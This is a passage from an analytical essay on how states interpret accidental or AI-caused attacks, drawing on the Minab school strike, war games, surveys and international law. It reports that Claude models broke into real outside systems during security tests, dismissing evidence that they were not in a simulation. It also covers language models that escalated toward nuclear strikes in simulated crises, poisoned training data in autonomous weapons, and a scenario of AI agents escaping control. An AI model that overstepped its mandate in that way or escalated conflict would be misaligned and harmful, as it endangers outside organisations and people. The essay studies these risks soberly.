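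The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards compound, but it was clearly a school to Iranians on the ground. Satellite images in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show that by December 2025 a wall separated the two, and that people were standing in front of the school.

Trump at first suggested that Iran might have hit the school itself. When reporters asked why nobody else in his administration supported this, he said he didn't know enough about it. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", as Lotz (2026) recounts in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The US government had still not formally accepted responsibility in September.

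Iran's foreign minister had concluded the opposite long before. Araghchi (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council on 27 March that the Americans and Israelis boasted of the most precise military and data systems in the world, so nobody could believe that the attack was "anything other than deliberate and intentional". He rejected the word "miscalculation". China Daily had reasoned the same way after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

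Later evidence suggests that the missile hit where it was aimed. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile, but it does not show that the people who chose the coordinates knew they belonged to a school. The mission accused the United States of an indiscriminate attack and of failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the report. The mission had asked to meet American officials but received no reply.

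### Old intelligence, ignored warnings or AI?

Outsiders still disagree about what led American planners to the wrong building, but the best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings, who said the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target when it passed the information to Central Command.

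The error went uncorrected for years, according to press reports that 25 senators summarised in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database.

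Another account puts more of the blame on the planners of 2026. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had carried repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". This is compatible with the first explanation, since old data made the error possible and heeding the warnings might have caught it. But it changes how blameworthy the error was, because a planner who ignored a warning would be like the commander who read the test report and sent the boat anyway.

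The role of AI is the least certain part. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. This shows that Maven was used in the campaign, but not that it proposed this target. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that this was a common kind of human error. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* points out that people now blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anybody used it.

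A subtler argument is that AI made the planners hurry. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled targeting, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. The argument is plausible for a campaign that needed many targets quickly. To test it for Minab, an investigator would need to know whether the target passed through Maven, who then reviewed it, for how long, and whether the warning was on that person's screen. The Pentagon presumably has much of this information.

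Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says the findings of the Minab school investigation were still unpublished on 26 November. Lawmakers said that a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, KEYT reported. In July, CNN's sources said the Pentagon had not yet ordered a necessary review of satellite images by intelligence analysts. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the 3 November elections.

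We cannot isolate Iran's military response to this strike because the two countries were already at war. Its diplomatic response is clearer. Iran, China and Cuba requested an urgent debate at the Human Rights Council, according to a United Nations transcript (2026), and Iran's president announced in September that he would raise the school in his speech to the General Assembly. Iran has had little reason to revise its view, because nine months have passed without an official account.

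The war also limits the comparison with A and B. Iran already knew that the United States meant to attack it, so the only question was whether the United States meant to attack children. If planners at a headquarters chose the school, the case is closer to the language model in A than to the boat.

### Cases with AI in control, 2026

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that hit the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone, which resembled a small model aeroplane, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Russian operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

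Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty on such weapons, asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target and not a victim. The question is fair for the three people who died, but the operators did intend an explosion at a petrol station, where civilians are likely to be. It is harder to establish why the drone hit the building. It may have malfunctioned, or Russia may never have tested its experimental software near buildings of that height. Investigators can identify the drone's chip from the wreckage, but not the tests Russia had run. Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions no Russian explanation. Russia was bombing Ukraine every night, so Ukraine had little need of one to decide how to respond.

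AI systems' mistakes have also affected some civilian organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. An affected organisation could, at best, see that an intruder had got in. Its own records could hardly show that the intruder was an AI model, what instructions it had, or that its owner thought the target was imaginary. The organisation depended on Anthropic for that information, just as B depends on A. Anthropic also judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, so an explanation that mentioned only the internet connection would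 have been true but incomplete.

### Why some cases calmed down

The table leaves out the Zaporizhzhia drone and the test intrusions, where no government had to decide whether to start a fight.

| Case | Deaths | First account from the responsible state | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 290 | Same day, with serious errors | No open retaliation, lasting belief that it was deliberate |
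| American drone | None | Same day: Iran said it meant to fire | The United States called off air strikes |
| Indian missile | None | Two days later | Protests, then calm |
| Drones over Poland | None | Same day: Russia denied aiming at Poland | More NATO forces, continuing dispute |
| Minab school | At least 156 | Partial, over several months | Accusations of war crimes during a war |

The most obvious difference between the incidents is whether anyone died. Leaders can accept a doubtful explanation more easily when nobody has. But deaths alone did not decide what happened. Iran lost 290 people in 1988 and still held back, probably in part because it was too weak to take on the United States.

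An accurate explanation seems to matter more than a fast one. The United States made a statement within hours of shooting down the airliner, then had to withdraw most of it, and each correction made the next statement easier to doubt. India took two days to explain its missile launch, which was far too slow for two nuclear powers. Its first account was also partly wrong, but it admitted from the start that the missile was Indian and should not have been fired. Pakistan could be angry about the delay without having to argue about who was responsible.

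It also helped India's case that its accident did not happen again. Within days of the drone incursion into Poland, another Russian drone entered Romania, and on 19 September three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Those fighters had pilots, so jammed drones could not explain their incursion. The later incidents don't prove that the incursion into Poland was deliberate, but they made it harder for Russia's neighbours to treat it as an accident.

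India dismissed the officers involved five months after the danger had passed, so the dates do not support the idea that punishing them calmed Pakistan. The United States, by contrast, gave its captain a medal. Punishment may affect how people remember an incident more than how they act in the week it happens.

The two sides also did not have to agree about intent to avoid escalation. Iran believed that the Americans had shot down its airliner on purpose, and it still made peace with Iraq. In 2019, Trump spoke of a possible mistake even though Iran had claimed responsibility for shooting down the American drone. Leaders' aims may have influenced how they interpreted an incident as much as their interpretation influenced their response.

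Five cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a fair sample. We know about them because somebody died, a government complained or a journalist found out. Two navies that settle a stray shot privately leave no public record. Accidents that started wars may also be missing, because they tend to be recorded as attacks. When the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, a naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain within weeks. A 1976 study for the US Navy concluded that a coal bunker fire was the more likely cause, though historians still disagree. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a night attack based on confusing radar and sonar readings, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day. A historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded that no attack had taken place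 that night.

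## What do experiments and war games show about reactions to machine accidents?

Past incidents differ in too many ways for anyone to say what made governments react calmly or angrily. The drone that Iran shot down in 2019 had no crew, but Iran also admitted firing on purpose, and Trump may have wanted to avoid a war anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving similar groups of people the same invented crisis, changing one detail between groups and comparing their reactions. They have changed whether an aircraft had a crew, how often a weapon makes mistakes, and whether a computer controls a nuclear launch. Hardly any have asked participants to judge whether a shot was intended, which is the question B faces after A's shots in the strait.

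### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional state, Katunia, had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the territory of an American ally, and each team had half an hour to plan an American response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

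None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on a team that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

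Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If losing a crew made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

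Katunia always fired on purpose, so both studies measured retaliation but not how participants judge intent. All the participants were American and most were military, and elected leaders might worry more about public anger. For the strait, the results suggest that A would stay fairly calm if B sank A's boat. They give less reason to expect calm from B, which is in the position of the teams that lost a crew.

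Restraint after each incident does not guarantee less fighting overall. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but argues that each operation is less likely to escalate. A review published by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that the book never combines the two effects. This matters because if drones doubled the number of incidents and cut the chance of escalation in each by a third, the number of escalations would still rise by a third.

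An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a case from February 2018 that escalated. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel responded with wider strikes around Damascus. The first raid shows that a drone can start a serious clash. The wider strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet, roughly as Lin-Greenberg's results would predict.

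### War games about AI

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game with AI and autonomous systems for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, much as Sacks suggests a state might. RAND's team expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to reduce tension.

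Of the war games, RAND's is the most similar to the exchange between A's boat and B's armed escort. But it was a single exploratory game, so we can't tell whether the same players would have escalated with slower, human-controlled weapons. RAND drew lessons about deterrence and escalation from it but did not measure how often players mistook an accident for an ordered action.

CSIS included a comparison group in two exercises in 2023. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised one nuclear power in a crisis with another. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, while the other group did not know this. Each player picked three responses from a list of 24.

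The groups' choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly, and over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, but a game with 29 players is weak evidence for such a general claim. With about 15 players in each group, even a rise from 30 to 60 percent in the share choosing a particular response would probably have gone undetected. The players also talked to each other, so their choices weren't independent.

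CSIS measured which responses players chose. The rival's intent came up only in discussion, where players disagreed about whether its first moves were hostile. They also worried that the rival's AI might misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack. The group that didn't know the rival's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy, partly to clear up this uncertainty.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that come closer to B's problem. Across four sessions, 50 current and former officials, analysts and other experts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

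Before they knew this, the players found that the two possible causes required incompatible responses. If China had ordered the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they would want China's help in shutting it down, which would be very hard to get while mobilising against China. Some steps made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. Participants also asked for a way to tell whether such an attack was accidental or intentional.

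All four sessions used nearly the same story, so Smith and colleagues could not compare players who heard about an accident with players who heard about an order. They recorded what players said they would do under each explanation, but not which explanation players tended to believe. The players' uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action. A report on other cyber exercises, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that doubt about whether a government was behind an attack made responses slower and more tentative. B might therefore wait if it is unsure who gave the order, but not if it expects A's other boats to fire next.

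### How the public judges weapons that make mistakes

If people expect autonomous weapons to make mistakes, they may find it easier to believe that a particular attack was a mistake. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) studied these expectations in a June 2022 survey of 999 US adults. Participants imagined a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria and said whether they would prefer the commander to send a drone controlled by a pilot or one that chose its own target.

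The researchers varied what people learned about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The percentages below the first row are approximate conversions from the reported odds ratios.

| What participants learned | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | 7 percent |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13 percent |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 60 percent |
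| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 65 percent |

Most of the change came from learning that the autonomous drone was even slightly safer. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A sizeable minority still wanted a human pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no figures estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. So they expected roughly one and a half times as many mistakes from the autonomous drone. If B's public thought the same way, it could be noticeably less likely to see the shots as intended. In the earlier calculation for the strait, 2 ordered shots and 2 accidents gave a 50 percent probability of intent. With 3 accidents, the probability would be 40 percent.

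Rosendorf and colleagues also told one group that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this did not make the autonomous drone more popular. In another survey, 57 percent of 1,037 people thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred. A government may therefore gain more public acceptance by showing a lower error rate than by promising to punish the responsible officer, at least before anything goes wrong.

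The team later worked with Anja Dahlmann on a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the results. Information about targeting risk had similar effects in all four countries, which makes it less likely that the American results were peculiar to the United States. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

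All of these experiments measured support for using a weapon, and none asked people to interpret an attack on their own country. A voter who thinks autonomous drones are unreliable might accept a neighbouring country's claim of malfunction, or be furious that it deployed them. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, note that we still know little about how people think about military AI.

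### Automated nuclear threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested in Britain whether people find a threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. The question arises from Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Participants read a story in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some read that President Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that he had handed the decision to an AI system and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

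The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023 and on 117 members of parliament in 2024. The table shows the effect of automation.

| What participants judged | Public | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Over 12 percentage points higher | About 39 percent either way |
| Chance of mistaken use if NATO does not attack | Over 13 points higher | No significant difference |
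| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | About 9 points lower |

A second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat seem more credible and an accident more likely, but its effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant.

The public perceives the credibility of a nuclear threat and the risk of an accident as rising together because both depend on whether a person can refuse to carry it out. A leader who has threatened nuclear war may hesitate to start one, which weakens the threat, but the same hesitation can prevent a war over a false alarm. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a computer error and did not pass it on.

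Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects 90 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of crises without an attack. Suppose also that a leader would order a launch after half of the real warnings and a tenth of the false ones.

| Who decides | Launch after a real attack | Launch without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 45 percent | 0.2 percent |
| The computer | 90 percent | 2 percent |

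Handing the launch decision to a machine doubles the credibility of the threat and makes an accidental launch ten times as likely. A state could reduce that risk with a better warning system, but it can't keep a human check against false alarms and also convince its rival that nobody will hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the other side may back down because it fears an accident.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to attack when the threat was automated but did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented danger would be easier to explain to voters. They also suggest that politicians may trust a country to test such a system properly before using it. If so, politicians might be slower than the public to believe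 that a launch was an accident, just as a good test record made B more suspicious of A in the earlier calculation.

The experiment measured participants' expectations about the future and did not ask them to judge why a launch had happened. It also used one scenario in one country, and each politician read both versions, which may have made the comparison more obvious to them than to the public.

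An automated nuclear threat is also easier to interpret than A's boat in one way. Russia had announced what would trigger a launch, so if NATO stayed within the limit and a missile came anyway, a malfunction would be a natural explanation. B may not know what makes A's boat fire, so if the boat hits B's coastguard ship, B can't tell whether the ship crossed an undisclosed limit or the boat malfunctioned.

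### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may ask language models for advice after an incident, so researchers have also tested models in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat-70b. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only one that had not been trained further on human ratings of its answers.

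In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this study to test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which they expected to be hard to restrain, and began from a peaceful situation. They ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

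One change was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Another was to make the model write about either the risks of its plan or ways to de-escalate before it chose an action.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48 percent |
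| Temperature 1, think about risks | 4.61 | −28 percent |
| Temperature 1, think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57 percent |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a drop of about 8 percent. The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. The countries still escalated somewhat over the fourteen days in every version.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that the 2024 finding depended heavily on how people set up the models. But they tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that never responded to an attack would get an excellent score even though a government might not want its advice.

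Other work also found large differences between models. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move war game and found that the models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. All the models named here are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would recommend.

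The fourteen-day simulations measured which actions the models chose, but did not test whether they could judge intent. The model playing the attacking country chose every attack, so a model that always assumed hostile intent would have been right every time. The same assumption could be disastrous in the strait if an incident there were an accident. A could test its headquarters model by giving it reports of real accidents and real attacks, with the outcomes removed, and asking how likely each was to have been deliberate.

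### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment in which participants all learned of the same attack but were randomly told that it was an AI malfunction, a human error or an order, though a little-known one may exist. Several studies come close.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on the American public that varied how much autonomy a weapon had. The experiments measured support, trust, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Participants knew it was a mistake, so the experiments did not test whether people would suspect that someone had planned the deaths.

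Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied blame in civilian accidents. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. Something similar might happen if A's boat misidentified the coastguard ship and its supervisor failed to stop it. B's public might blame the supervisor and overlook the faulty model, which A could then leave in service. But blaming a supervisor for carelessness is different from believing that A ordered an attack.

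People may also blame someone who acted before the supervisor. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that people usually give more weight to the event closest to the harm, but that this preference nearly disappears if someone earlier in the chain broke a rule and the later person did not. People would then be likely to blame the officer who sent the boat into untested waters.

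Intent may matter less than B's dilemma suggests. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes a survey about cyberattacks in which the reason given for an attack affected support for retaliation less than the attack itself. Support for harsher responses rose with the severity of the damage. If people react to a shooting in the same way, the deaths of two sailors might lead to similar demands for revenge whatever explanation A gave. Blaming the machine could also make things worse, because the research cited by Just Security suggests that experts may forgive AI errors less readily than human ones.

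Researchers could test whether people care about intent by stating the cause of an incident as an established fact. All participants would read that A's boat had killed two sailors. A third would also read that its software had malfunctioned, a third that an operator had made an error, and a third that A had ordered the shots. Participants would then choose a response.

To find out how people judge intent, the researchers would have to withhold the cause of the shot. Participants would see only what B could see, along with A's explanation, and estimate the probability that A ordered the shot. The researchers could vary whether the boat had a crew and whether it had a good test record. Bayes' rule implies that a good record should make people more suspicious after a shot. It might instead make them less suspicious, because they may assume that a government that tests carefully is also honest.

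Such a study would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that favour retaliation. If 50 percent would retaliate after an order and 40 percent after a malfunction, n is about 385 per group, so three groups would need roughly 1,150 people. A survey of the public can afford that many, but politicians are much harder to recruit. With 117 politicians in three groups of 39, a survey could detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

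Exercises with officials could show the reasoning behind the numbers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran simulated AI crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Organisers could give some groups a malfunction and others a planned attack, with identical early evidence, and record when each group decided what had happened. Ideally they would do this in countries that are real rivals, since Americans judging the fictional country of Katunia have no history with it to affect their suspicions.

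## What does international law say when an AI system uses force by mistake?

B's leaders have to judge whether A meant to shoot and work out what the law allows them to do in response. No treaty deals specifically with AI systems that attack another country by mistake, so lawyers apply general rules. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the use of force against other states, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, cover when a state is responsible for breaking such rules and what it then owes.

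Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council, has examined how these rules might apply to AI systems that use force in self-defence. She asks whether the act was the state's own, which rule it may have broken, how careful the state had to be, and whether the state has an excuse. She calls her conclusions tentative because she has very little government practice or scholarship to draw on.

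### Are the shots A's own act?

If state A's autonomous boat fires on state B by mistake, A is almost certainly responsible. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) argues that an autonomous weapon is only a tool of the people who use it, so an unintended engagement is an act of the state whatever caused it. It is enough that A's officers sent the boat as part of their duties, and B doesn't have to trace each bullet back to an officer's decision.

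According to Gaeta, Boutin argues in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that when nobody can interrupt a weapon, its link to human conduct is too weak, and would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that Boutin accepts the link for software that only advises, because commanders chose to use it, and commanders also choose to use a weapon that fires by itself. Gaeta's reply seems right, but the state is responsible on either view.

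Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also connects the weapon to the state through the commander who authorised it. She thinks this could be unfair to the commander if the weapon had passed its legal review, was used in conditions like those it was tested in, and malfunctioned anyway. For future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state. The state would then be responsible even if no commander had done anything wrong.

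A therefore cannot disown the shots by blaming the software. Gaeta warns that if it could, states would routinely excuse themselves by blaming models that nobody can explain. But the fact that the shots were A's act does not make them unlawful.

### How careful does A have to be?

A and B are at peace, so the main rule is the UN Charter's ban on force. Self-defence would justify the shots if B had attacked or, in some governments' view, was about to attack. B had not attacked and was not about to, but the boat misidentified B's ship as an attacker. The Charter does not specify whether a mistaken belief in an attack can make force lawful.

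| Standard | When A has broken the law |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever no real attack took place, however careful A was |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | If A did not really believe in the attack, or a careful state would not have made the error |
| "Abundance of caution" | If A skipped demanding extra checks before fielding, even if most states would skip them too |

Article 51 of the UN Charter can be read as imposing strict liability, because it allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs rather than when a state believes one is occurring. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a reference page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, adds that mistakes are not on the International Law Commission's list of excuses.

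The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts honest and reasonable mistakes, but only when a state has to react without time to deliberate. Deeks thinks this is roughly the standard governments would accept. The standard fits an autonomous weapon awkwardly. Although the boat had only seconds to react, the people who designed, tested and deployed it had years to deliberate, so a court would have to judge mainly what they did.

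Deeks therefore argues that a state that lets AI start using force should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack the system, and test it against another system playing the enemy. She would prefer governments to accept that reasonable care already includes these checks. If they don't, she proposes "abundance of caution" as a higher standard.

In wartime, humanitarian law also requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions. Lawyers disagree here too about whether a mistaken attack breaks the law. Pacholska thinks a commander who did everything feasible to verify a target, but honestly mistook civilians for fighters, has not broken the rule against attacking civilians, while Gaeta thinks the attack still breaks it.

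### What governments have argued

The closest precedent is from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The United States called it a "lawful act of self-defense" and denied legal liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*. It offered the victims' families money as a humanitarian gift and wanted to bypass Iran's government. In *Denial of Liability*, a State Department account, Leich (1989) stresses the captain's belief that an Iranian military aircraft might attack his ship within minutes. Deeks notes that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other countries seemed to agree that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible.

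Iran sued in 1989. It argued that even a genuine misidentification would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the shooting any less unlawful. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000) records that the two countries ended the case by agreement in February 1996. The judges therefore never ruled on whether a reasonable mistake is a defence.

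The court left the question open again in 2002. Nigeria had sent troops into the Bakassi Peninsula and argued that, if the land turned out to be Cameroon's, it had made a reasonable mistake. The court ruled that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon but did not decide whether Nigeria had used force unlawfully.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) argues that a state can break the ban on force without intention or negligence. He acknowledges that most commentators disagree. Many think a state must intend to use force against the country it hits, in which case a pure malfunction would not breach the ban. Buchan points to the UN debate after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which China called the attack a violation of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". He also finds no government statement on cyber operations that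 makes intention or negligence a condition.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. China did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and a government may take a stricter view of other countries' cyberattacks than of its own malfunctioning boats. Buchan also holds a state responsible only for effects it caused, and he links causation to whether a reasonable state would have foreseen those effects. State A could then argue that nobody could have foreseen the shots, so its test results would still matter. But it could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had taken sensible precautions against a danger it did foresee.

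In *Prohibited Force*, Pobjie (2024) takes a middle position and treats hostile intent as one indication that an act is a use of force. The Lieber Institute's *The Meaning of Prohibited “Use of Force” in Article 2(4)* applies this kind of test to a state that deliberately creates space debris, which then destroys another country's satellite. The act would be at least reckless, but perhaps not a prohibited use of force. Sending an untested boat into a crowded strait is similar, because A chose to take a risk but did not intend the result. But the boat, unlike the debris, is a weapon and killed two people, so A would find it harder to argue that it had not used force.

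### Deeks's three cases

Deeks imagines a state, A, that fields armed underwater vehicles. They stay at sea indefinitely and launch missiles when they perceive an attack on A.

In one case, the AI in State A's vehicles is flawed, although A has put them through its standard tests, some of them in realistic conditions. The vehicles mistake the peaceful passage of two of State B's warships through A's territorial sea for an imminent attack and sink them. A has clearly broken the law under strict liability, but may not have under the reasonable-mistake standard, provided it can show that it took sensible precautions. Even then, A might owe B compensation, though lawyers dispute this. Deeks thinks a reasonable state would deactivate the vehicles and retest them.

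She expects A would fail the stricter standard, because thorough testing should have prevented the error. That seems too confident. Even after 3,000 trials without an error, the error rate could still be just below 1 in 1,000, so a very careful navy could still sink those warships.

In the poisoned-data case, B secretly tampers with the data A's vehicles learn from. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship from a third country, C, for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship, which can carry 1,000 passengers, and at a naval centre in C. If B tampered with the data before A tested the vehicles, A is probably responsible, assuming that reasonable security would have kept B out and reasonable tests would have revealed the damage. A has a better defence if B hacked the vehicles after the tests. B may also be responsible for using force against C if it could foresee that its sabotage might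 make the vehicles launch missiles.

The last case resembles the exchange between A's patrol boat and B's armed escort. Just outside A's territorial sea, A's vehicles scan some of B's vehicles with sonar. B's vehicles jam the sonar, so A's fire warning shots, and B's then sink A's vehicles. Deeks thinks both countries were probably careless. Jamming is not very threatening, so A should perhaps have programmed its vehicles to give other warnings before shooting, and both navies should have expected to meet each other's machines. In 2015 such meetings might have been rare enough to excuse the navies for not expecting one, but they no longer are.

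| Case | Under reasonable care | Under "abundance of caution" |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | A may have acted lawfully, if it can prove its care | A is probably responsible |
| Data poisoned before testing | A is probably responsible | A is probably responsible, unless its security was excellent and it could not have foreseen B's skill |
| System hacked after testing | A may have acted lawfully or have an excuse | A is probably responsible, unless its security was excellent and it could not have foreseen B's skill |
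| Two systems provoke each other | Both are probably responsible | Both are responsible, more clearly |

### When is a malfunction an excuse?

If the shots broke a rule, State A could still plead force majeure. This excuse covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond a state's control, that makes it materially impossible to obey the rule. A state can't use the excuse if its conduct helped create the situation or it had assumed the risk.

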